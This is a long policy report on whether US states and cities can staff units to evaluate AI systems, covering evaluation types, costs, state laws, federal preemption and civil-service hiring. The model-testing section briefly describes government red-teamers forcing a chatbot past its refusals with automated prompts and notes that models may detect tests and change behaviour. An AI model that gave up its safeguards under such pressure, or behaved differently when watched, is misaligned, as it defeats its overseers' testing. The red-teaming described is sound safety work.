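# Can State and Local Governments Build Real Capacity to Evaluate AI Systems?

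## What evaluating an AI system involves and what states are asked to do

Evaluating an AI system means finding out how it behaves and whether that behavior is acceptable for its intended use. The companies that build or sell AI do most of this work, but in the past few years several US states and cities have passed laws that give public officials a part in it. Most of these governments have little experience testing software for danger or bias. They now need evaluation capacity, meaning the ability to test AI systems, or to check someone else's tests, competently, repeatedly and with staff who stay.

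How hard it is to evaluate an AI system depends on the task. A good policy analyst can read a company's safety plan in a few days. Finding out whether a chatbot would help a user make a biological weapon takes specialists, computing power and the company's cooperation. Legislators tend to use "audit", "assessment" and "evaluation" loosely, so it helps to separate these tasks before asking who could do them.

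Two systems will serve as examples. One is an imaginary hiring tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant and passes the highest scorers to a recruiter. The other is Mythos, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models). Its maker, Anthropic, announced it in April 2026 but held it back from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

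### Four kinds of evaluation work

The least demanding job is document review, reading a company's safety plans, incident reports and other filings to judge whether they are complete and plausible. An official checks the filing against the list of contents the statute requires, compares it with last year's filing and with press reports, and sends the company questions. For Mythos, the filings would include the developer's account of its own tests for dangerous abilities. For the hiring tool, they might include only a vendor's description of what the program scores. The work requires no computing power and no access beyond the filings, but the reviewer must be technical enough to notice, for example, that a company tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released. The reviewer sees only what the company wrote, so even a skilled one can miss errors in a complete, plausible filing.

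Audit checking means judging whether an audit done by someone else used sound data and methods. With the hiring tool, the checker would ask whose applications the auditor used (this employer's, or a pool from all the vendor's customers), what the auditor did about applicants who gave no sex or race, and whether the published figures come out the same when recalculated from the raw counts. With Mythos, the checker would mostly ask how much effort went into the tests, including which version the outside evaluators had, for how long, with what tools, and how many times they tried before concluding that the model could not do something. A statistician with a laptop can do the first check, but the second needs someone who has run such tests before. In both cases the checker needs the auditor's working data, which a law may or may not entitle the government to see. Who picks the auditor also matters.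 Safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

Outcome testing means running statistical tests on a system's decisions, for example for error rates or bias between groups. Suppose the hiring tool scored 600 men and 400 women, and passed on 240 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. Dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths (0.8) that US employment agencies have long used as a rough warning line. The tester then asks whether chance could explain the gap. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives

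z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 3.2

where 0.36 is the selection rate for everyone together. If the tool really selected men and women at the same rate, a gap this large would turn up about once in 800 tries. With only 100 applicants in the same proportions, z drops to about 1.0, and the tester could conclude very little.

Outcome testing uses undergraduate statistics that any computer can run, but the data are hard to get. The tester needs records of individual decisions along with applicants' sex and race, which employers may not have or may not want to share. Error rates are even harder to measure, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. A tester with access to the tool itself can avoid some of these problems by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Mythos doesn't produce a single set of decisions to count,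 so outcome testing applies to it only once it is used for a particular task, such as sorting benefit claims.

Model testing is hands-on experimentation with an AI model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. When The New York Times visited the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, four of the institute's experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The model refused when they asked in various ways, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it stopped refusing. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks, had recently taken about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The team reports such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness.

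Measuring a model's abilities takes more preparation than breaking its safeguards. Staff first choose a question, such as whether the model could break into a company's network, and then build a test to answer it. For cyberattacks, the test is usually a cyber range (a simulated network with weaknesses in it) or a set of puzzles in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Staff give the model tools, run it many times because its behavior varies, and compare the results with what a skilled person can do. One attack the institute uses has 32 steps and would take a skilled hacker 20 hours; The New York Times reported in May 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it released findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Presumably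 it already had the ranges and people who knew how to use them.

This work requires machine-learning engineers, security specialists, chemists and biologists, some with security clearances, and enough computing power to run a large model thousands of times. Ideally, testers also get the model before release, along with a version with its safeguards switched off, which only the developer can supply. A model may also detect a test and change its behavior, which the institute studies as a separate problem.

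Some testing tools are now available ready-made. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has a new platform that grades models on exclusive data. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes a benchmark of chemistry risks that the company Scale AI has published for government agencies. A state with two or three engineers could rerun a public test, but inventing a new one or noticing that an old one no longer measures anything is harder.

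### What full model testing costs

The natural comparison is Britain's AI Security Institute, which lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding (about $88 million), priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and access to leading models before release. It will receive a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't state the period this funding covers.

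In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, with most offers falling between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395. The post is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff, so the British state made an exception to offer this much. A US state would probably have to do the same, because a civil-service classification (the official job category that fixes a post's duties, entry requirements and pay range) leaves a manager little room to negotiate salary. Even with the exception, many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them called a "tour of duty".

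Despite its funding, the institute has no regulatory power, and companies give it access voluntarily. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained, but the institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Each account may be true of different companies. The institute has still found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

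The American counterpart is much smaller. In the autumn of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Sources disagree about its budget. Congress allocated it $10 million, according to a letter from House members (2026) asking for more. NIST (2026), its parent agency, reports a budget of $11.0 million and plans to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts it at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has said the center likely needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page, which would roughly match the British budget.

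A headcount and pay scale for CAISSI, the American center, are hard to find. It tells applicants that its teams are small, that they must work in person in Washington or San Francisco, and that they must be US citizens. Its leadership has been unstable. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, noted in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that one head left after four days in April and the next resigned in July after three months. By November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

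A state institute with a tenth of the British institute's technical staff and budget would have ten technical people and nearly $9 million a year, almost as much as Congress allocates to the national center.

### What the laws require

Most of the duties that states and cities have taken on require far fewer resources than this kind of evaluation. The table sorts the main recent duties by the kind of work they create for officials.

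| Law or order | What officials have to do | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| New York: RAISE Act | Receive frontier developers' transparency reports and safety evaluations | Document review |
| California: SB 53 | Receive frontier developers' safety plans and incident reports | Document review |
| California: SB 813 | Decide which private bodies qualify to assess AI systems | Audit checking |
| Illinois: frontier model act | Rely on private evaluators' findings about developers | Audit checking |
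| New York City: Local Law 144 | Enforce a bias-audit rule for automated hiring tools | Audit checking |
| Colorado: replacement AI law, from January 2027 | Enforce disclosure rules | Document review |
| California: AB 302 | List the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use | Document review |
| California: governor's order of March 2026 | Write certification and purchasing standards for AI vendors | Document review, perhaps some testing |

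Colorado has moved toward requirements that are easier to staff for. It passed one of the first comprehensive state AI laws, then repealed it and replaced mandatory risk-management programs with a narrower framework based on disclosure (Sofi, 2026, *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*).

No row in the table assigns model testing to a government's own employees, but these governments still need people who know how to test. Checking an audit takes much of the skill needed to conduct one, although it looks like desk work in the statute. An official who has never calculated an impact ratio from messy data will have trouble telling a good bias audit from a bad one. An official without testing experience will have similar trouble choosing which private firms may assess a frontier model, where more is at stake.

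### Whether states should do it

The case for state evaluation starts with what the federal government has not done. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it a month later. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters say the move could bring the center more prominence and money. But federal testing does little to help state officials judge whether a model is dangerous if the results are secret.

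States are also closer to some of the harms. They run unemployment insurance and health-insurance exchanges, and biased hiring tools screen out their residents. Siegel Singh (2026), in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons*, adds that states can correct mistakes faster because they have shorter legislative cycles and can run pilots or pass laws that expire on a set date.

Siegel Singh favors state action, but the article also contains the best argument against it. States are taking on these duties without the AI expertise of federal agencies and large employers, and the staff who must carry out the laws often lack time and money too. If only a few hundred people in the world can test a frontier model properly, spreading them across fifty state capitals seems a poor use of their skills. States would also duplicate much of the work. Mythos is the same model in Albany and Sacramento,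 so a second team running the same 32-step attack would learn little new.

The duplication argument is strong for frontier models but weak for hiring tools. A hiring tool's results depend on who applies, what the employer is looking for and where it sets the cut-off score, so a test in one city is weak evidence of how the tool will perform in another. No national institute will check every employer in New York. This suggests dividing the work, with a national body or a pool of states testing each model once and outcomes tested locally. That would work only if the national body published its results.

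Opponents also complain about conflicting rules. President Trump has attacked "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has argued that state regulation will impede the market's growth. A company that must file different safety reports in several states, on different schedules, has a real grievance, but it concerns rules rather than evaluation. Two states can run different tests on a model without placing conflicting demands on its developer, and states could agree on one reporting form while keeping their own evaluators.

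### Federal preemption

The dispute over conflicting rules has become a fight over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

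In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order on a national policy framework for AI, aiming for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Quinlan described a November draft that included a task force for litigation over state AI laws and limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration found "onerous". Such an order can intimidate states or cost them money, but only Congress or a court can override a state statute. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, therefore argues that preemption will require a bipartisan deal.

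The most developed attempt at one is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require frontier developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents. It would also protect whistleblowers and provide for independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. In return, states would lose some of their powers for three years. Section 121, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

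The bar's scope depends on what "development" means. On a plain reading, it would cover the New York, California and Illinois laws on frontier developers but not a city rule about how employers use a hiring tool. Rules that fall between these are open to dispute. If a state required a vendor to test its hiring model for bias before selling it, a court would have to decide whether that regulates the model's development or its use.

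Few people are entirely happy with the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but judges it net-negative as written because its preemption is too broad. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The White House has been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

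Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. These are still proposals, so the state laws remain in place.

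This uncertainty may make hiring harder than a clear defeat would. States offer experienced evaluators a fraction of the private salary, so they have to attract them with interesting work and job security. That security is doubtful if Congress might abolish the duty next year. Budget officials will also be slow to create permanent posts or a new civil-service classification for a law that may not survive, so the jobs become short contracts, which are harder to fill. A three-year bar would be particularly awkward. Few legislatures would pay a team to wait that long with nothing to enforce, so the staff would be gone by the time the duty returned.

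If Congress passes Section 121, someone hired only to read frontier developers' safety filings could have no work left. A statistician who tests decisions for bias could move to the state's own benefit systems or to ordinary discrimination cases, so a state unsure of what Congress will do might sensibly hire the statistician first.

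## Hiring and keeping technical staff in state government

A state that wants to hire a statistician to evaluate AI systems will usually have to use the same personnel system it uses for programmers and security analysts. AI evaluators are too new in state government to have a track record, so the record of state IT agencies is the best guide to how such a hire would go. Ordinary technical staff stay longer than many people assume, and fewer security officials now complain that they can't find applicants. They complain more about funding, which matters most for a new kind of post because a legislature has to fund it before anyone can apply.

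### AI officers without budgets

The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) represents the officials who run the states' central IT agencies. In November 2026 it published a survey of state AI officers, who direct their governments' AI work. The survey covered 33 states and territories, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). Fewer than 20% of states had a chief AI officer or similar official in 2023. By 2026, at least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI, and 25 had an official with AI in their title.

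| What state AI officers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| First person to hold the role as now defined | 76% |
| Too few staff, among their biggest challenges | 75% |
| No dedicated AI budget | 56% |
| Can set statewide AI policy alone | 44% |
| Share that power with another body | 16% |
| Can enforce compliance | just over half |

About 18 governments have an AI officer but no AI budget. These officers can still draw on the general IT budget, but they have to compete for that money every year with network repairs and software licenses. Nearly half also lack the power to enforce policies. If one of these officers found that an agency's benefits software was making biased decisions, they could only try to persuade the agency to fix it.

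The posts are also easy to abolish, because most were created by a state CIO's directive rather than a statute or governor's order. *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (NASCIO, 2025), which had 51 respondents, found that CIOs had a median tenure of just over two years. Twelve CIO posts changed hands in 2024, and another nine had changed hands in 2025 by the time of the survey. An evaluator hired under one CIO will probably soon work for another, who may have different priorities.

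AI officers mostly oversee the AI that state agencies use. Nearly all of their states have AI policies, and 83% have a process for reviewing uses that agencies propose. In most cases, this means reviewing documents. Someone else, such as an attorney general, often enforces laws on frontier developers or private employers, so the survey is only indirect evidence about who could enforce those laws.

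A state can recruit an AI leader from industry. Illinois created the post of chief AI officer in 2025 as its "principal executive and policy authority" for AI. GovTech's *Illinois’ First Chief AI Officer Is From the Private Sector* reported in June 2026 that the state had given the job to Kader Sakkaria. Hiring one senior leader is much easier than hiring a team, though, because the job comes with a title and influence, and the state needs only one person to accept.

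States already struggle with one duty to check software. A 2024 federal rule requires state websites and apps, including those bought from vendors, to work for people with disabilities. In NASCIO's 2025 survey, 54% of CIOs had no funding for accessibility services. One state had asked three times for money to hire a coordinator and test for compliance, and had been refused each time. To make sure vendors complied, 92% of CIOs relied on contract terms, while only 22% carried out regular audits. Accessibility is far easier to test than AI, since much of the work is running a checker over a web page and trying the page with a screen reader. Most states don't regularly audit vendors even for accessibility, so if they are given a new duty to audit AI vendors without funding, they will probably rely on contract terms for that too.

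### Turnover and vacancies

Vermont's Agency of Digital Services, which runs the state's IT, has about 340 permanent civil servants. It lost 7.0% of them in fiscal year 2025, compared with 12.0% for the state's civil service as a whole, according to the Vermont Department of Human Resources' *State of Vermont Workforce Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Retirements made up more than a third of the agency's departures. Its turnover had been 15.8% in fiscal year 2022, when private employers were hiring aggressively after the pandemic. The agency's vacancy rate was 6% in fiscal year 2025, down from 14% in 2021.

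By contrast, the entry-level programming job, IT Systems Developer I, had a turnover rate of 22.9% and a vacancy rate of 14.3%. The turnover rate reflects only about four departures from a group of 18, so it could be quite different in another year. But it fits a pattern across Vermont's government, where more than 40% of the people who quit in 2025 did so within their first year. Someone who leaves an evaluation team that soon has spent much of their time there learning the job.

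Texas has higher turnover overall, but turnover among its information technology staff was not above the state average in fiscal year 2025. *An Annual Report on Classified Employee Turnover for Fiscal Year 2025* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2026) puts statewide turnover at 15.4%, the lowest in 15 years, and turnover on the pay schedule that covers most professionals and managers at 11.8%. Five groups of occupations exceeded the state average: criminal justice, social services, health, custodial work and insurance.

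These numbers are probably a poor forecast for AI evaluators because of the other employers who want to hire them.

Anyone who can test a frontier model has several offers from AI companies, more than a database administrator in Montpelier would get. So turnover in an evaluation unit would probably be closer to the rate among the junior developers than to the rate for the agency as a whole.

Security staff are a closer comparison, because in most state governments they come nearest to being able to test a model's hacking skills. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026) reports survey responses from the chief information security officers of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands, collected starting in late October 2025. The share of officers who put a shortage of available professionals among their top five barriers fell from half in 2022 to 22% in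 2026. But inadequate staffing remained a leading concern, and 16% reported budget cuts, up from none in 2024. NASCIO and Deloitte suggest that hiring has become easier but that limits on headcount and budgets keep states from fully staffing up.

The same officers have lost confidence in their current staff. Only 22% said their staff had the skills the job required, down from 47% two years earlier. This is probably because the job became harder, as attackers began to use AI and security offices took on new duties. The share of these officers who oversee their agencies' adoption of emerging technologies rose from 43% to 69% over the same period. AI evaluation changes at least as fast, so a state that fills every post could still fall behind if it doesn't pay for training.

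Vacancy rates don't show where states lack money for technical staff, because they count only posts that a legislature has funded. A state with no AI evaluators and no plan to hire any would report no vacancies for evaluators.

States can also cut funded posts. In May 2026 Colorado's central IT office cut 173 employees and replaced its CIO, according to StateScoop's *Colorado IT office lays off 170 staff, names new CIO* (2026). The office said it had "not delivered well enough" for several years. A lack of cash was apparently not the only reason for the cuts. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the state auditor had criticized the office for not fully acting on cybersecurity recommendations, and that a legislator had questioned why its cash fund had grown to $36 million. Layoffs on this scale make it harder for a state to offer job security in place of a high salary.

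### Why hiring takes months

A state agency that wants to hire a machine-learning engineer to check audits of hiring tools first needs permission to add a post, then has to fit the job into a civil-service classification. If the closest match is a general programming class, the advertisement may carry that title, the required experience may be wrong for the job, and the pay range will be that of a general programmer. The agency can ask the personnel department to create a new class, but someone then has to describe the duties, compare them with those of other jobs and choose a pay grade. Few managers would think this worth the trouble for a single engineer.

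Hiring lists can narrow the choice further. Under many civil-service systems, the personnel office scores applicants on an examination or on their education and experience, and the manager must choose from the top scorers. These rules exist to stop politicians from giving jobs to their friends, and they work best when many people do the same job and one test can rank them. An examination for programmers is a poor measure of who can design a good test of a chatbot. If the list is several months old, the best people on it may have taken other jobs.

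Some governments also require employees to live in the state or work in an office. This makes it much harder to hire specialists in testing AI models, who cluster in a few cities, than accountants, whom the state can find in any large town. Only 25% of state cybersecurity offices offered remote work in 2022, according to a NASCIO presentation on the cybersecurity workforce. The national testing center also requires in-person work, but its offices are in Washington and San Francisco, where AI researchers are much easier to find than in most state capitals.

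Vermont's digital agency took an average of 84 days to fill a post in 2025, and 66 of those days passed after the hiring manager had candidates to consider. The Vermont Department of Human Resources attributes the slow choice to small pools of applicants across the state government, where 30% of openings drew five or fewer. Advertising the job and assembling the candidates took 19 days. That includes the ten working days of posting that the union contract requires, so abolishing the posting period would save two weeks at most.

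Few state CIOs seem to see slow hiring as the main problem. NASCIO and the National Governors Association (2023) reported which single step, apart from higher pay, CIOs thought would most improve recruitment and retention. In 2022, 35% chose retraining current employees, 31% chose bringing job titles and classifications closer to those in the private sector, and only 6% chose faster hiring. Support for changing the classifications had barely moved since 2017, which suggests that many states had agreed with the idea for five years without acting on it.

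### Pay

The Colorado Governor's Office of Information Technology wrote in 2021 that state salaries "continue to fall further behind the market". In Texas's 2025 state exit surveys, better pay or benefits was the second most common reason for leaving, after retirement.

To help the state hire and keep staff, the Texas legislature gave eligible employees a 5% raise in July 2023 and another 5% in fiscal year 2025, with a minimum of $3,000 each time. Someone who started on $100,000 would have gained $10,250 a year from the two raises. By comparison, the technical allowance at Britain's AI Security Institute can add about $94,000 a year to a salary.

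States can't plausibly raise salaries enough to match AI companies, but they don't have to for every job. A statistician who could check bias audits might otherwise work for a university, a hospital or an insurer, all of which pay far less than a frontier AI developer. The gap between state pay and what a candidate could earn elsewhere is largest for people who can test frontier models, which is another reason for a state to begin with audit checking and outcome testing.

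### What the reforms changed

In NASCIO's 2024 survey, Robinson and Ward (2024) asked 49 state CIOs which measures other than pay had done most to attract and keep technical staff. Retraining current employees was chosen by 68%, more remote work and the removal of four-year degree requirements by 64% each, and better job titles and classifications by 62%. The CIOs were judging reforms they had introduced themselves, so their answers are weak evidence of how many extra people the reforms brought in or how long those people stayed.

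The value of each reform also depends on the job. Dropping degree requirements should help a state find people who test systems by attacking them, because many good hackers are self-taught. The share of state security chiefs reporting this reform rose from 6% in 2024 to 20% in 2026. Dropping the requirements would help less in hiring statisticians, since most people with the necessary training have a degree anyway. Retraining could teach a data analyst to check bias audits competently within months. It is much less likely to teach someone to judge whether a developer tried hard enough, in its safety tests, to get its model to help with a cyberattack.

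Texas offers the best evidence on pay and classification. Along with the raises, its legislature moved more than 500 job classifications to higher salary groups. Turnover on the professional and managerial schedule then fell from 14.1% in fiscal year 2023 to 11.8% in 2025. The state auditor attributes part of the drop to the raises. A weaker job market could also have reduced turnover, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because Vermont's overall turnover rose slightly between 2024 and 2025 while Texas's fell from 16.5% to 15.4%. Some of the improvement may be temporary. The auditor thinks some employees delayed retirement to benefit from the raises, since some of their pensions depend on their 36 highest-paid months.

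By 2021, Colorado's IT office was hiring half of its staff outside the classified service, where the state personnel department's pay rules barely applied. This gives managers more freedom over titles and salaries, but such employees usually have less protection against dismissal. That may not bother an engineer with other offers, but someone who accepted a lower salary in return for security has more reason to worry, particularly after the layoffs of 2026. Other governments hire engineers for fixed terms, so both sides agree on the departure date in advance.

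### Privacy officers and technologists

The growth of privacy jobs is some evidence that states can build a new specialty. By April 2026, 31 states had a chief privacy officer or someone else who handled privacy across the government, according to NASCIO's *Privacy Persevering* (2026). The number had risen steadily across NASCIO's earlier surveys, as data breaches and public concern pushed states to act. States created these jobs without a federal privacy law to rely on, so the parallel with AI is fairly close.

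The comparison is less close on skills. A chief privacy officer writes policies, trains staff and reviews how agencies handle personal data, and a lawyer can do most of that. The subtitle of NASCIO's survey mentions "limited resources", which suggests that many of these officers lack a technical team. The 31 posts, like the rapid spread of AI officers, therefore show that states can create and fill a senior policy job.

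Technologists who work for attorneys general and privacy regulators would be a better test. They trace where an app sends its users' data, for example, which is closer to evaluating an AI system than anything in a privacy policy. Public figures on how many there are and how long they stay are hard to find. An attorney general can investigate one company at a time, subpoena its records, and pay an outside expert to do what the office can't. A staff of two or three is therefore useful for bringing a bias case against one employer, but not for checking every audit that a law requires.

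### What a ten-person unit would deliver

Turnover and slow hiring combine to leave a unit smaller than its budget suggests. Let *a* be the share of staff who leave each year and *t* the number of years it takes to fill a post. An average employee stays for 1/*a* years, and the post then stands empty for *t* years, so the share of posts filled at any time is

(1/*a*) / (1/*a* + *t*) = 1 / (1 + *at*)

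If a quarter of a unit's staff leave each year and a post takes eight months to fill, the average share of posts filled is 1 / (1 + 0.25 × 0.667), or about 0.86. A unit with ten posts therefore has about 8.6 people on average. If new staff take six months to learn the work and stay four years on average, an eighth of those people are still learning, which leaves about 7.5 productive staff.

Vermont's figures allow a check on this. The table assumes the same six months of learning in every case.

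| Case | Leave each year | Time to fill a post | Filled, of 10 | Productive, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 25% | 8 months | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Vermont's IT agency, using its reported hiring time | 7.0% | 84 days | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Vermont's IT agency, using its actual vacancy rate | 7.0% | 11 months (implied) | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Vermont's junior developers, using their actual vacancy rate | 22.9% | 9 months (implied) | 8.6 | 7.6 |

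With Vermont's reported hiring time, the formula predicts that 2% of the agency's posts will be empty. The real figure is 6%, which would mean that posts stay empty for about 11 months. Part of the difference arises because the state counts only the time from when a manager files the opening to when a candidate is hired, which leaves out any delay before the filing and the wait for the new employee to start. Promotions and moves to other departments also empty posts without counting as turnover, and an agency may leave some posts open to save money. Anyone planning an evaluation unit should therefore treat a state's official time to hire as a minimum.

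The junior developers leave at almost exactly the rate assumed in the invented example, so it is plausible that an evaluation team would lose a quarter of its staff every year.

Average staffing levels understate the problem for a small unit whose members can't replace one another. Suppose a test needs a statistician, a machine-learning engineer, a security specialist and someone who knows employment law. If each is present and productive 75% of the time, independently of the others, all four are available only 32% of the time (0.75 to the fourth power). A state could reduce this risk by training staff to cover for each other or by sharing specialists with neighboring states.

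The midpoint of the British institute's advertised salary range is about $140,000. Assuming benefits and overheads add 40%, each person would cost $196,000 a year and a fully staffed unit just under $2 million. That would pay for people to check audits and test outcomes. Full model testing, at the institute's spending per head, would cost more than four times as much.

In the invented example, the state pays for 8.6 people and gets the work of 7.5, so each productive person costs about $224,000. If a 20% raise cut turnover by half, the unit would have 8.7 productive members at about $251,000 each. Each productive person would cost more, but all four specialists would be available 56% of the time instead of 32%. Halving turnover is an optimistic assumption, since turnover among Texas's professionals fell by only about a sixth after two 5% raises and the changes to job classifications. Halving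 the time to hire, with no raise, would give the unit 8.1 productive members, so it would gain more from keeping people than from replacing them quickly.

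## Digital-service teams and fellowship programs

A state that can't compete for permanent technical staff can recruit people for two or three years instead. Some join a digital-service team, a small government unit of engineers, designers and product managers. Others come through fellowships that place them in ordinary agencies. Both routes have brought skilled people into state government, and a few of the teams have become permanent. But they mostly build websites and online services, and little of their work so far has involved evaluating AI.

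### State digital-service teams

At least 17 states officially run digital-service teams, according to StateScoop's *Under a new governor, New Jersey will keep its innovation office*. Their size and cost are hard to compare. In November 2025, the Digital Service Network's *Government Digital Service Team Tracker*, a database run from Georgetown University, covered 36 federal, state and local teams but had complete organizational and budget data for only a quarter of them.

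The Colorado Digital Service, a unit of the state's central IT office, openly relies on fixed terms. When Governor Jared Polis announced it, he invited technologists to do a "tour of service", GovTech reported. One designer post was to last about three years, with state benefits and a possible extension. The state's *Digital Service Expert* advertisement offered $130,000 a year, not far below the midpoint of the salary range at Britain's AI Security Institute. So a state can pay well for a few technical jobs, although this one was for a web specialist, who would have fewer lucrative offers than someone who can test frontier models.

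Some of the team's money is also temporary. In its *Joint Technology Committee Hearing* (2025) presentation, the Colorado Office of Information Technology asked legislators for three technologists to help agencies use generative AI. In the first year, they would fill the equivalent of 2.8 full-time posts and cost $542,180, or about $194,000 per full-time post. The team expected to cover $79,250 of this from its existing grants and its agreements with other agencies. Grants are a workable way to start a post, but someone has to replace the money when they end.

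Colorado's small, experimental digital service survived the May 2026 layoffs at the Colorado Office of Information Technology, and its former director, Sarah Tuneberg, took over the whole office. The Colorado Sun reported that only 36% of the office's customers were satisfied, against a target of 67%, and that the office wanted to copy the digital service's method of embedding small teams with the agencies they serve. The office created 98 new jobs to fit this method, a little over half as many as it cut. It also put its AI work and the digital service in the same division. The office's *FY26 Performance Plan* lists building digital-service capacity as part of Governor Polis's two-year agenda, but his term ends in January 2027 and his successor may have other plans.

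New Jersey tried to protect its team from this risk. The Office of Innovation, which Governor Phil Murphy created in 2018, long depended on what its head, Dave Cole, called "one annual grant". In January 2026, two weeks before leaving office, Murphy signed the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act establishing the New Jersey Innovation Authority* (2026). Only the legislature can dissolve the new authority. Its chief can hire, pay, promote and dismiss staff without following civil-service rules. A 13-member board will choose future chiefs, but the governor can veto its decisions.

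The incoming governor, Mikie Sherrill, kept Cole, and her proposed budget for fiscal year 2027 added $13.3 million for the authority, according to Insider NJ's *Sherrill Budget Prioritizes Education, Government Efficiency*. This is only weak evidence that the law worked, because Sherrill belongs to Murphy's party and apparently wanted the office anyway. Under the law, the authority still has to request an appropriation every year, so a hostile governor could cut its funding without abolishing it.

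The authority may also take money from private foundations, charge fees for its services and recover costs from the agencies it helps. Charging agencies suits a team that builds call-center software, because an agency that likes the software will pay for more of it. An evaluation unit funded this way would depend on the agencies whose AI it might have to criticize.

Digital-service teams can also show results more easily than evaluation units can. New Jersey estimates that better digital services added $167 million to the state's economy in 2024, according to Route Fifty's *New Jersey’s innovation office first to be enshrined in state law* (2026). An evaluation unit's best result might be a harmful system that an agency never bought, which is hard to show in a budget request. But avoided spending can be estimated. Colorado's digital staff say that testing a rough prototype with users before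 signing a contract avoided more than $1.5 million in first-year spending. Legislators may also listen to an argument about wasted money. StateScoop reported that Virginia created its digital-service team after discovering millions of dollars in "bad state contracts" for IT projects that were never completed.

Other teams vary in legal status and size. California put its Office of Data and Innovation into law in 2023, and Route Fifty's *How state and local governments can build digital service teams for success* (2026) gives it as an example of a clear mandate. Maryland's digital-service leader inherited eight people whose duties included building websites, according to the Beeck Center. Teams can also sit in a governor's or mayor's office, as Route Fifty's *New guide aims to help build digital service teams* (2026) describes. This placement should make other agencies more cooperative, but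 it ties the team to one politician.

### Why fixed terms attract people and lose knowledge

A fixed term limits how much pay an engineer gives up to work for the state. Someone who would earn $80,000 more a year in industry knows that a two-year term will cost them $160,000, and they can then return with experience few of their colleagues have. The state benefits too, because a temporary post doesn't commit future legislatures to a salary.

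The person's departure probably does more harm in evaluation than in web design. A good website keeps working for a while after its designer leaves, but a bias test has to be repeated when the tool or the applicants change. This year's result is comparable with last year's only if both testers used the same rules for excluding records. The departing tester also knows which data fields are unreliable and which questions the vendor avoided.

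A variant of the earlier staffing formula shows the effect. Suppose each person serves *T* years and spends the first *L* years learning the work, and the post then stands empty for *g* years. The share of time for which the post has a productive holder is

(*T* − *L*) / (*T* + *g*)

The table keeps the earlier assumptions of six months to learn the work and eight months to fill a post.

| Arrangement | Share of time with a productive holder |
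|---|---|
| Two-year term | 56% |
| Three-year term, as in Colorado | 68% |
| Two-year term, after which half stay for another four years | 75% |
| Two-year term, with each successor starting six months early | 100% |

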